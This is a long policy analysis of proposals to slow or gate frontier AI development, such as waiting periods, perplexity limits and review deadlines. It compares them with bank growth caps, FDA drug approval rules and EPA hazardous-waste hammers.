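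Research continues during the wait, but with the older model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs

w(1 − 1/s)

days of progress. A 75-day wait therefore costs 12.5 days if the new model would speed up research by a fifth, and 50 days if it would triple the speed. The rule costs little while AI gives researchers modest help and more as AI takes over the work, which is also when Amodei's concern becomes more serious.

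Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if they applied throughout the acceleration, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that every incremental improvement is covered, while Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models. Fennick could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed the wait.

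Critics think these delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the loss of human control. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days if no progress happened during them. If researchers kept working with older models a third as useful, the gain would fall to 56 days. Lifland calls the longer wait a good first step but would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead can't provide that much time.

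Developers could use the waits for testing, but the rule doesn't require them to. Fennick could leave its new model untouched for 75 days and have the same freedom on the 76th as a rival that had studied its own model carefully. Amodei separately proposes requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. A law could combine the two proposals by ending the wait after 75 days only if the developer had completed its assessment. Once both conditions were met, the limit would still lift without any action by the agency.

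Amodei's capability thresholds would be default-off if an official had to decide to block each model that crossed one. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. This objection is serious for any system of approvals, but it matters less for a waiting period, which applies without anyone judging whether the model is safe.

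Congress has no bill on the waiting period yet. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article, notes that Amodei names no sponsor or legislative text, and contrasts the proposal with a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If the department didn't go to court, the developer could continue.

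### Pachocki's limits on perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts the token that actually comes next. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed as a basis for common limits, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

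In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's internal code. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. The argument for a limit rests on this uncertainty, because developers can see scores falling before they learn what a model with a given score can do.

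Each limit would stay in force until developers reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a second system to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. If nobody made the safety advance, no developer could go further. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a starting date. No limit would apply until the companies agreed on both.

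If they chose 0.70, a company at 0.76 could continue for a while and then face a cap. Its researchers would have a strong reason to work on monitoring, which is an advantage over a wait that expires regardless of progress. But the limit would lift for everyone at once, so each developer might leave the expensive work to its rivals. Developers would also all benefit from declaring the milestone reached, so an outside body should judge whether it has been.

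Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses gains made after pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. He adds that a score doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

A limit on perplexity can miss years of progress. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Comparing scores between companies looks more manageable. Microsoft's reported score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens in the same way. Other companies would need shared test data and a measure that doesn't depend on how they divide text. Google DeepMind researchers also object, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety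 Limits*, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

It is hard to choose a safe number because the lowest possible score is unknown. If it is 0.30, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13 per cent of the avoidable error. If it is 0.60, the same improvement removes 37.5 per cent and may bring a much larger jump in ability. Pachocki's "other measurements" are therefore essential, but the proposal doesn't specify them.

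OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed something similar for superintelligence, also without giving numbers. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold.

### Moving resources instead of freezing them

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a milder response. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP's August report tries to turn this vague term into a policy. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to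 move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or making society better able to withstand their effects.

IFP writes about "incentivizing" the move but doesn't say how. If the incentive were a tax credit, Fennick could turn it down and keep its automated research running at full speed. The policy is therefore default-off, since no limit applies unless someone sets the thresholds and the government then offers a strong enough incentive. IFP says that even if the policy works as intended, AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

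The plan's strength is that Fennick can keep earning money from its chips. If it can use the 100,000 chips from its research programme to serve hospitals and software companies, the limit costs it far less than $144 million a month, and its customers gain. A government could keep such a limit for a long time. IFP criticises a ban on new data centres partly because it would deny new computing power to people working on other problems, including safety. A weakness of IFP's own plan is that serving more customers also brings in money that Fennick can spend on research later.

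Under a default-on version, a company that crossed the threshold could use no more than a share of its computing, set in advance, for automated AI research until a regulator approved its safety plan. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on research computing is closer to this than IFP's incentives are. But IFP also wants policies that do little harm if the risks turn out to be small and that don't create a regulator likely to misuse its power. A compulsory limit would be harder to reconcile with both aims than incentives are. For now IFP recommends preparation, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times the figure AP reported in November.

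### Two limits on a bank

American regulators have twice restricted the growth of Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, until it fixed problems they had found. The first time, the problem was its bankruptcy plan. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to explain how they could go through bankruptcy without endangering the rest of the financial system. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly find a plan deficient and the bank doesn't fix it in time, they may impose tougher capital rules or restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations. If the bank still hasn't fixed the plan two years later, they may order it to sell assets or businesses.

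In April 2016 the two agencies rejected the plans of five large banks and gave them until 1 October to correct the deficiencies. Four did so without sanction. Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies, so on 13 December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They warned that if its next plan, due by 31 March 2017, also failed, they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their 30 September 2016 level. The bank submitted a better plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017.

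The second case took much longer. Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and on 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank had 60 days to submit plans for improving board oversight and risk control. The Federal Reserve had to accept the plans, and the bank then had to adopt them, carry them out and pass an independent review.

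The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first review, but the cap lasted until 3 June 2025, seven years and four months after it began. An official decision imposed the limit, as with the Anthropic export directive, but inaction would then have kept it in place.

The two cases suggest that the condition for lifting a limit matters at least as much as the limit's severity. In 2017, Wells Fargo could satisfy the agencies with a better plan, but the 2018 cap required it to change how a company with more than 200,000 employees worked. A strict limit on AI might last only months if the law lifts it when a regulator approves a safety plan. If the developer must first carry out the plan, legislators should choose a limit they can tolerate for years.

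They may be able to tolerate a cap that long. Wells Fargo kept serving its customers and earned almost $20 billion in 2024. But the cap was expensive. From the end of 2017 to the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's stayed near $1.9 trillion. Even at that cost, the bank was slow to fix its problems. In December 2022, almost five years into the cap, the federal consumer finance regulator ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over mismanaged loans and accounts, though some of that misconduct predated the cap.

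The Federal Reserve also had to relax the limit once. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it let Wells Fargo exceed the cap to make emergency loans to small businesses under two federal programmes. The bank had to give its gains from those loans to the Treasury or to non-profits that helped small businesses. Because the exception was narrow and unprofitable, it gave the bank no reason to stop fixing the problems that had led to the cap. An AI law could include a similar exception, for instance by letting a restricted developer work on an urgent medical problem but not keep the profit.

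Dodd-Frank's gradual tightening is also worth copying, but with the steps on fixed dates. Under Dodd-Frank, the two agencies must decide to impose each step, so a bank with a bad plan stays unrestricted if they do nothing. An AI statute might instead freeze Fennick's research computing if it had no approved plan after six months, and stop new training after eighteen. Fennick would have time to write a good plan before the severe limit arrived. This schedule wouldn't suit a danger that was already present, because the limit would be mildest at the start.

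The comparison with banking is weak in two ways. Other banks could serve the customers that Wells Fargo turned away, so the cap barely affected the economy, whereas a limit on every frontier developer leaves customers with only foreign or weaker models. Wells Fargo could copy controls that other large banks already used, but nobody has yet shown how to keep a very capable model under control, so more pressure on Fennick won't necessarily produce a solution.

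Bank supervisors also have long experience and regular access to a bank's records. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies is modelled on bank supervision. But these evaluators would start with far less experience of what to look for.

A fixed cap also limits less in AI than in banking. A bank with $1.95 trillion in assets can take bigger or smaller risks with them, but its size stays the same. If better algorithms kept tripling the value of each chip every year, a developer with the same chips could do the equivalent of about 2,200 times as much training after seven years.

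## What happens when the regulator is late with a decision?

A regulator may miss its review deadline even when a developer has filed a good safety plan. American law once let companies in other industries proceed after such delays. Until 1962 a company could sell a new medicine if the FDA hadn't objected in time, and until 2016 it could make a new chemical under a similar rule. Congress reversed both rules, so new medicines and chemicals now stay off the market until officials decide.

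If the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on a new frontier model, the restriction should probably continue for about another month, after which a named official should have to decide. But experience with drug and chemical regulation suggests that no default can make up for having too few reviewers, and that the choice of default mostly determines who suffers from the shortage.

### Four ways to treat a missed deadline

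Suppose Fennick files its plan on 1 February 2028 and still has no answer on 1 May, when the authority's 90 days have run out. The statute could provide for any of four results.

| Rule after the deadline | What Fennick may do | Who pays for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continued prohibition | Nothing new until the authority decides | Fennick, and people who would have used a safe model |
| Deemed approval | Release the model | Anyone an unsafe model harms |
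| Interim permission | Keep offering its existing model, but release nothing new | People exposed to the existing model, if it is unsafe |
| Escalation | Wait while a more senior official decides | Fennick for a short time, then whoever bears the result of a hurried decision |

None of these rules directly penalizes the authority for being late. It only faces complaints, from the developer if a model is held up and from the public if an unreviewed model does harm. Interim permission, as in the EU's chemicals law, suits only products already in use. Escalating the case to a senior official produces a decision only if that official acts, so the law still needs a final default for when they don't.

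### How American drug law changed its answer

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, an application for a new drug took effect on the sixtieth day after filing. The FDA could postpone that date in writing, but not beyond the 180th day. To keep the drug off the market, the agency had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order of refusal before the application took effect.

The FDA could refuse an application because it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. The company therefore had the burden of proof, much as Malgieri and Pasquale want for AI developers, but even an application with no decent evidence would succeed if the FDA did not refuse it in time.

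According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, drug regulators learned that they could in practice extend the review period by asking for more information. By the end of the 1950s, the average review took about seven months, although the basic period was two months.

This tactic kept thalidomide, a sedative, off the American market. Its American distributor applied in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman attributes the outcome to luck and to a degree of dedication that no system should count on.

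Some Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the 1938 law exempted drugs that doctors were investigating. According to Seidman, the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including 624 who were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* prohibited the sale of a new drug without an approval in effect. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. If it does neither, it has failed in its duty, but the company still can't sell the drug. According to the FDA, Margaret Hamburg, who later led the agency, counted the old 60-day rule among the serious shortcomings of the 1938 law.

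The Cato Institute (2024) doubts that the 1962 law would have stopped thalidomide, and quotes two drug researchers who think the drug would have reached the American market anyway. This is a fair criticism of the law's tests but a weaker one of its new default, since thalidomide's dangers were discovered abroad while Kelsey was still waiting for better data. A slow review can protect people simply because evidence of harm may emerge before it ends, although nobody would design a system to rely on that.

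### Lost drugs and avoided harm

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the costs of the 1962 law by modelling how the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, then projecting the model into later years. The law appeared to have cut the number from 41 a year to 16, as Mulligan (2021) recounts in *Peltzman Revisited*. Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by avoiding useless drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million more through weaker competition. The net effect was similar to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

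Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that this method attributes to the law every drop the model can't explain. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law, and advances in toxicology would have made testing more expensive anyway.

Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20 per cent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 made up only 5.5 per cent, according to Grabowski and colleagues. These figures make it hard to believe the FDA's defence that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. The number of new American drugs also fell by 54 per cent relative to the number in Britain, which suggests that worldwide causes don't fully explain the decline.

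The law therefore probably caused a good part of the decline, but these studies can't show how much of it came from the new default, because Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked and gave the FDA control over human trials. By one estimate, the cost of developing a drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972, and waiting for approval can explain only a small part of that increase.

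A smaller episode is better evidence of what happens when a regulator doesn't decide. FDA staff told Seidman about an official who could block new heart and circulation drugs, distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. Under the 1938 rule, the official would have had to get a refusal issued, on grounds the company could contest, but after 1962 the official could block a drug just by not approving it.

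The harm the law prevented is harder to count. The FDA told senators that the benefits far outweighed the drawbacks but didn't measure either. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where many drugs arrived earlier, and concluded that Britain had gained more from early access than it had lost through side effects. But practolol, a heart medicine, was one of the drugs Peltzman told senators were available only in Britain. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, which American patients avoided partly because their regulator was slow.

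### Ninety days for a new chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. It could start production after 90 days unless the agency acted or extended the review, to 180 days at most. Companies had little reason to send much evidence. The agency estimated that only about 15 per cent of notices included any health or safety test data. Officials could demand tests only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without test data.

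Congress changed the rule on 22 June 2016. A company now has to wait until the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, or imposes restrictions to address the risk. If the agency misses its deadline, it must usually refund the company's fee, and it must still finish the review. This is a rare attempt to make a regulator pay for its own delay, but it doesn't work very well. The standard fee is $37,000, which does little for a company that has lost a year's sales, and refunding it takes money from an agency that is already short of funds. Companies also often agree to suspend the deadline because they would rather wait than get a hasty refusal.

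The new rule applied at once, even to notices already under review. By January 2017 the agency's caseload had roughly doubled, from its usual 300 to more than 600. That August the agency announced it had cleared the backlog. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically finished fewer than a tenth of these reviews within 90 days. In May 2025 the agency counted 504 new chemicals whose reviews were past the legal deadline.

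Congress replaced a rule that allowed new chemicals if the agency didn't respond with one that banned them until it did, but the agency didn't yet have enough staff to respond. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. It would have helped to give the agency a year or two to prepare, with reviewers' salaries already funded. The delays don't prove that the old rule was better, because many of the chemicals it let through had no safety data at all.

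American drug law still treats the regulator's silence as permission at an earlier stage, when a company wants to test a drug on people. The company may begin 30 days after submitting its plan unless the FDA orders a hold. The agency can also halt a trial later, and a trial usually exposes far fewer people than a sale would, so overlooking an application does less harm. Fennick's statute could use the same rule. If the authority hadn't objected after 30 days, Fennick could give the model to, say, 500 named testers while general release waited for approval. The law should set the number of testers because a company could otherwise expose many people before approval, as happened when 20,000 Americans took thalidomide as an "investigational" drug.

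### Decisions made just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for a promise of faster reviews. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law forces it to meet these deadlines, and if the agency misses one, the drug stays off the market. Even so, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

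Hurrying to meet deadlines may have made some of the FDA's decisions worse. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the deadline drugs, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

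The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five black box warnings, said the agency's records had missed many as well, and published the raw data with a 151-page memo. In *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, KFF Health News reported the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 deadline drugs (about 13) and 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). The dispute over a few warnings mattered because the rate for deadline drugs would fall to 9 per cent if five of the 13 were errors.

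The cause is also uncertain. Drugs with worrying results may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, then harm patients because they were risky all along. A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions pile up before deadlines and that approvals made then have more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli respond in *Time Enough for Safety* that the follow-up left out obvious confounding factors and contained clear errors. After cleaning the data, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had been an economist on the FDA's side of the 2008 dispute, so neither side was neutral.

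Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. About a fifth of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Because these dates have nothing to do with a particular drug, it is harder to attribute the whole pattern to difficult drugs taking longer. This still isn't a clean experiment, because officials choose which files to finish before Christmas.

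The evidence suggests that a rigid deadline is risky, even where a late decision keeps the product off the market. A reviewer with doubts about an AI model shortly before the deadline should be able to extend the review once, for a stated reason, without the extension counting as a failure in the agency's statistics. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines.

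### A late evaluation of an AI model

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make the most capable models undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the testing centre since renamed CAISSI, before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed the law's deadline for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

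In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examines the proposal closely and points out that the requirement would be weakest when the centre was most overloaded. The requirement might also never take effect if Congress never funded the centre properly, because OpenAI wants the evaluations to become compulsory only once the centre has enough expertise and capacity.

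Less is lost under the late-evaluation rule than under deemed approval in a system where release requires approval, because even a prompt and alarming evaluation wouldn't stop the release. The main loss is information, since developers would have to publish the centre's findings and explain how they responded, and an unfinished evaluation would leave them little or nothing to publish. The law would also have to specify when the evaluation period starts. If it started before the developer had handed over the model and the tools for testing it, a slow handover would leave the centre less time to evaluate the model.

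OpenAI's rule does protect developers from a government that blocks a model by never replying. A company can challenge a refusal and the reasons for it, but it has much less to challenge if the government never answers. This concern is plausible, given that ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

Khan suggests replacing the automatic release with a time-limited extension. How long it should last depends on how likely the authority is to finish. Take the same invented numbers as before, with a 2 per cent chance that the model is unsafe (p), $50 billion of harm if it is (H) and a benefit of $0.3 billion a month if it isn't (B). Suppose the model goes on release if the authority still hasn't finished after D extra months, and that a safe model always waits the full time. If q is the chance that the authority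 reaches a correct decision during the extension, the extension is worthwhile only if

q > (1 − p)BD / pH

A one-month extension makes sense only if q, the probability that the agency finishes within the extension, exceeds about 29 per cent, so it can be worthwhile even when the agency will probably be late again. For a three-month extension, q has to exceed 88 per cent.

### Reviews and release cycles

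AI developers replace their products much faster than drug companies do. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The FDA's target for deciding on an ordinary drug is ten months. If a decision on GPT-5 had taken that long, the public would have got it in June 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group.

A steady delay is less harmful than this comparison suggests. If every review takes three months, customers still get each improvement, but three months late. A growing queue is worse. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and the authority can review only 16 of the 20. Under deemed approval, four models a year are released without a full review. Under continued prohibition, four models are waiting at the end of the first year, which adds three months to the wait for the next one. After two years the queue adds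 six months, and developers are waiting for permission to release models they have already replaced.

Developers would respond to delays by submitting fewer models, and they might hold back small improvements, including safety fixes, until the next big release. The law therefore has to define which changes need a new review. OpenAI's proposal calls for clear thresholds but doesn't give any. The difficult cases fall between training a new model from scratch, which should require a review, and correcting a spelling habit, which shouldn't. One example is a month of extra reinforcement learning that makes a model much better at hacking.

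### Staff, fees and outside assessors

In the example, the authority could eliminate the queue by raising its capacity by a quarter, which would help under either default. The American testing centre would need to grow much more. A draft House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies funding of about $100 million a year, according to Khan, ten times the budget that AP reported in November. Khan thinks computing power for the tests would be fairly cheap. The larger costs would be secure facilities for classified work and experts whom AI companies can pay far more. Special hiring powers would let the centre recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap. The centre would also need conflict-of-interest rules for staff who came from the companies or hoped to join them.

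Fees could cover much of this. $100 million spread over 20 reviews a year comes to $5 million a model, or 1 per cent of a $500 million production cost. In 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News.

The default affects whether companies will support such fees. Drug companies had a strong reason to pay for more reviewers in 1992, because a slow FDA kept their products off the market. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer with a model ready for release would lose little if the centre were short of staff, and might prefer that. If release stays prohibited until the regulator decides, the richest companies in the field have a reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator. This is probably the best argument for continued prohibition, provided that the companies don't find it easier to lobby for repeal.

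Charging fees for reviews doesn't always make them faster. The FDA must by law decide on generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, within 180 days, but the law sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Congress introduced fees for these reviews in 2012. By 2015 the median approval time had risen from 32 months to 42, according to Mulligan, who suspects that the incentives were weaker because faster approvals took profits from established manufacturers. From May 2017 a new FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a priority, and Congress renewed the fees with instructions to favour drugs that had few competitors. Monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73 over the next two years, then fell to 61 in the two years after Gottlieb left. Lack of money evidently wasn't the only cause of delay, but these figures can't separate the effect of the new law from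 that of the new management.

Governments can also let accredited private assessors do some of the testing. Khan argues that this makes sense when officials have too much work, as with the many cloud services that sell to the US government. With about five frontier developers, government staff could probably start sooner and would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor. ARI expects the work to eventually exceed what the government can handle. It proposes starting with government examiners and adding private ones for each type of risk only after the regulator certifies that enough of them are competent. That order seems right, since few outside firms can do this work yet. If a law relied on them from the first day, their delays could also hold up a model.

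ARI's plan also shows how hard it is to apply one default to everything, since delay would end some restrictions and prolong others. An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, and would lapse later if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. But if a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the work would stop until they settled the matter.

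Fennick's statute could use escalation to keep the wait short. On 1 May the case and the authority's unfinished findings would pass automatically to a cabinet secretary, who would have 30 days to approve or refuse the plan and publish the reasons. If the secretary also missed the deadline, the prohibition would continue and Fennick could ask a court to order a decision. The secretary would know less about the model than the reviewers, and might give in to pressure from the company or its rivals. But escalation would bring each delay to the attention of someone who can send the authority more staff.

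## What happens when the safety rules themselves are never written?

Agencies sometimes never write the rules that Congress orders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave financial regulators nine months to write rules on executive pay. They were still publishing proposals in May 2024 and still have not finished, as Lipton points out in *Statutory Hammers*, a 2026 essay on how to draft laws that avoid this outcome.

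One remedy is a statutory hammer, a strict rule in the law itself that takes effect if the agency fails to issue its own rule in time. After years of delay, EPA wrote rules on time when it faced a ban on burying hazardous waste, largely because its leaders didn't want the ban. An AI pause that lasts until safety rules exist wouldn't pressure officials who like the pause to write them, and officials who dislike it could end it by issuing weak rules.

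### Delay, lawsuits and the strict default

If a law orders an agency to write rules but sets no default, the activity it meant to regulate stays legal until the agency acts. Companies gain from every month of delay, and officials who dislike regulation can wait. A "hammer" provision sets a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. This default is usually harsher than anything the agency would have written, so companies have a reason to help the agency finish, for instance by sending it data that supports a milder rule.

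Lipton, who works at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, is more interested in what happens after the agency acts. American companies now routinely challenge new rules in courts they expect to be friendly. Suppose an AI rule costs Fennick R a year, the strict default would cost it S, and a lawsuit has a chance w of striking the rule down. Ignoring legal fees, the expected yearly gain from suing is

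wR without a hammer, and w(R − S) with one.

If Fennick has a 30 per cent chance of overturning a rule that costs it $40 million a year, suing is worth an average of $12 million a year without a hammer. If a hammer would impose a default costing $100 million a year, suing loses Fennick an average of $18 million a year, because winning would replace the rule with the more expensive default. Lipton adds that a hammer may divide trade associations, since the default would hurt some members more than others. Judges would also find it harder to present striking down a rule as a neutral return to the way things were.

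All this depends on how Congress words the default restriction. If the restriction applies only when the agency misses its deadline, a court could strike down a rule that the agency issued on time and leave nothing in its place. The statute should say that the restriction applies whenever no valid rule is in force.

An earlier study, Magill's *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (1995), examined how a hammer in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act affected the FDA. The Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 8 November 1990, gave the FDA two years to overhaul American food labels. If the FDA had no final rules by then, its own proposals would become final. Magill found that this pushed the FDA to settle the main disputes and strengthened its position against food companies and the rest of the executive branch. Opponents couldn't win by stalling, because the FDA's proposals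 would then become final unchanged.

The hammer also had costs. According to Lipton's summary of Magill's article, it drew FDA staff away from other work and imposed an inflexible timetable. The FDA published its final rules in January 1993, about two months after the deadline. But the agency had wanted to overhaul food labels before Congress acted, so the case mainly shows that a hammer can help a willing agency overcome resistance. The hazardous-waste law is a better test of how a hammer affects an unwilling agency.

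### The ban on burying hazardous waste

In 1976 Congress gave EPA 18 months to write rules for handling hazardous waste. EPA issued the first meaningful ones in early 1980, and only because a court had ordered it to. The agency then withdrew or postponed several requirements under President Reagan. Congress responded in 1984 with amendments containing 76 deadlines. Erik Corwin studied the results in the Harvard Journal on Legislation's *Congress Issue* (1992).

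The amendments banned companies, in five stages, from disposing of hazardous waste on land unless EPA had set standards for treating it first. The last three stages covered about 450 substances, which EPA had to divide into thirds by danger and volume.

| Wastes | EPA's deadline | Result if EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| "California list", including liquids with cyanides, toxic metals or PCBs | 8 July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
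| First third of the rest | 8 August 1988 | Soft hammer, then a ban from 8 May 1990 |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Soft hammer, then a ban from 8 May 1990 |
| Last third | 8 May 1990 | Ban on land disposal |

Under the soft hammer, a company could keep putting untreated waste in a landfill or surface pond if the site met strict new construction requirements and the company had no practical way to treat the waste. The hard hammer of May 1990 removed that option. A company could then bury untreated waste only if it showed, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that nothing hazardous would escape for as long as the waste stayed dangerous, and hardly any site could meet that test.

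By Corwin's count, EPA met all eight deadlines that had hammers and missed well over half of the others. Congress's auditors thought it had missed one of the eight. Of the 62 deadlines without hammers that had passed by April 1988, EPA had finished the required work for only 24, often late. It issued the last of the five land-disposal rules on 8 May 1990, the day the hard hammer would have taken effect (EPA 1990).

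The soft hammer seems to have been less effective. That last rule covered 349 listed wastes, more than twice the 150 that would make up a third of 450. EPA had apparently left many wastes from the first two groups under the soft hammer and dealt with them only when a full ban was imminent.

EPA's record on newer wastes also suggests that automatic bans speed up rule-writing. EPA had six months to set a standard for any waste it listed after 1984, but Congress attached no automatic ban to that deadline. EPA missed it, the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the agency worked through the backlog and other court-ordered changes in four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. This is unusually good evidence because the same agency was doing much the same job with and without the bans.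 It still overstates their effect somewhat, because Congress put bans behind the rules it cared about most and would have watched those more closely anyway.

Money was part of the reason for the speed. In testimony that Corwin quotes, Richard Fortuna said that officials set the waste programme's budget mainly by counting the court-ordered and hammer deadlines it had to meet. He also said that the hammers led companies to produce more data on waste treatment, and faster, than EPA could have obtained otherwise. Fortuna represented waste-treatment companies, which gained customers from the ban, but the claim fits the rest of the record and is what one would expect from Karkkainen's theory of harsh defaults.

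### Rules on time, but not the rules EPA wanted

The hammer also made the rules worse in some ways. In 1986 EPA proposed to base its standards on risk. The proposal would have let small amounts of a substance escape from a landfill if they were harmless, stopped requiring treatment once a waste was safe enough, and rejected any treatment more dangerous than burial. Eleven members of Congress objected that parts of the plan broke the law. EPA adopted a simpler method, which required companies to match the results of the best demonstrated treatment technology.

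A court later found this method reasonable but EPA's explanation of it inadequate. In its new explanation, the agency said it hoped to set risk-based limits eventually but couldn't yet because too much was uncertain. Meanwhile it needed some standard, since the hammer would otherwise leave most hazardous waste with no legal means of disposal.

EPA also soon stopped comparing the risks of treatment and burial. If every treatment for a waste had been riskier than burial, the agency could not have set a treatment standard, and the ban would have applied. Companies therefore had to treat some wastes even where burying them untreated might have been safer. For several oil-industry wastes, burning was riskier for the public than burial in nearly half of the comparisons, according to an industry association that Corwin cites.

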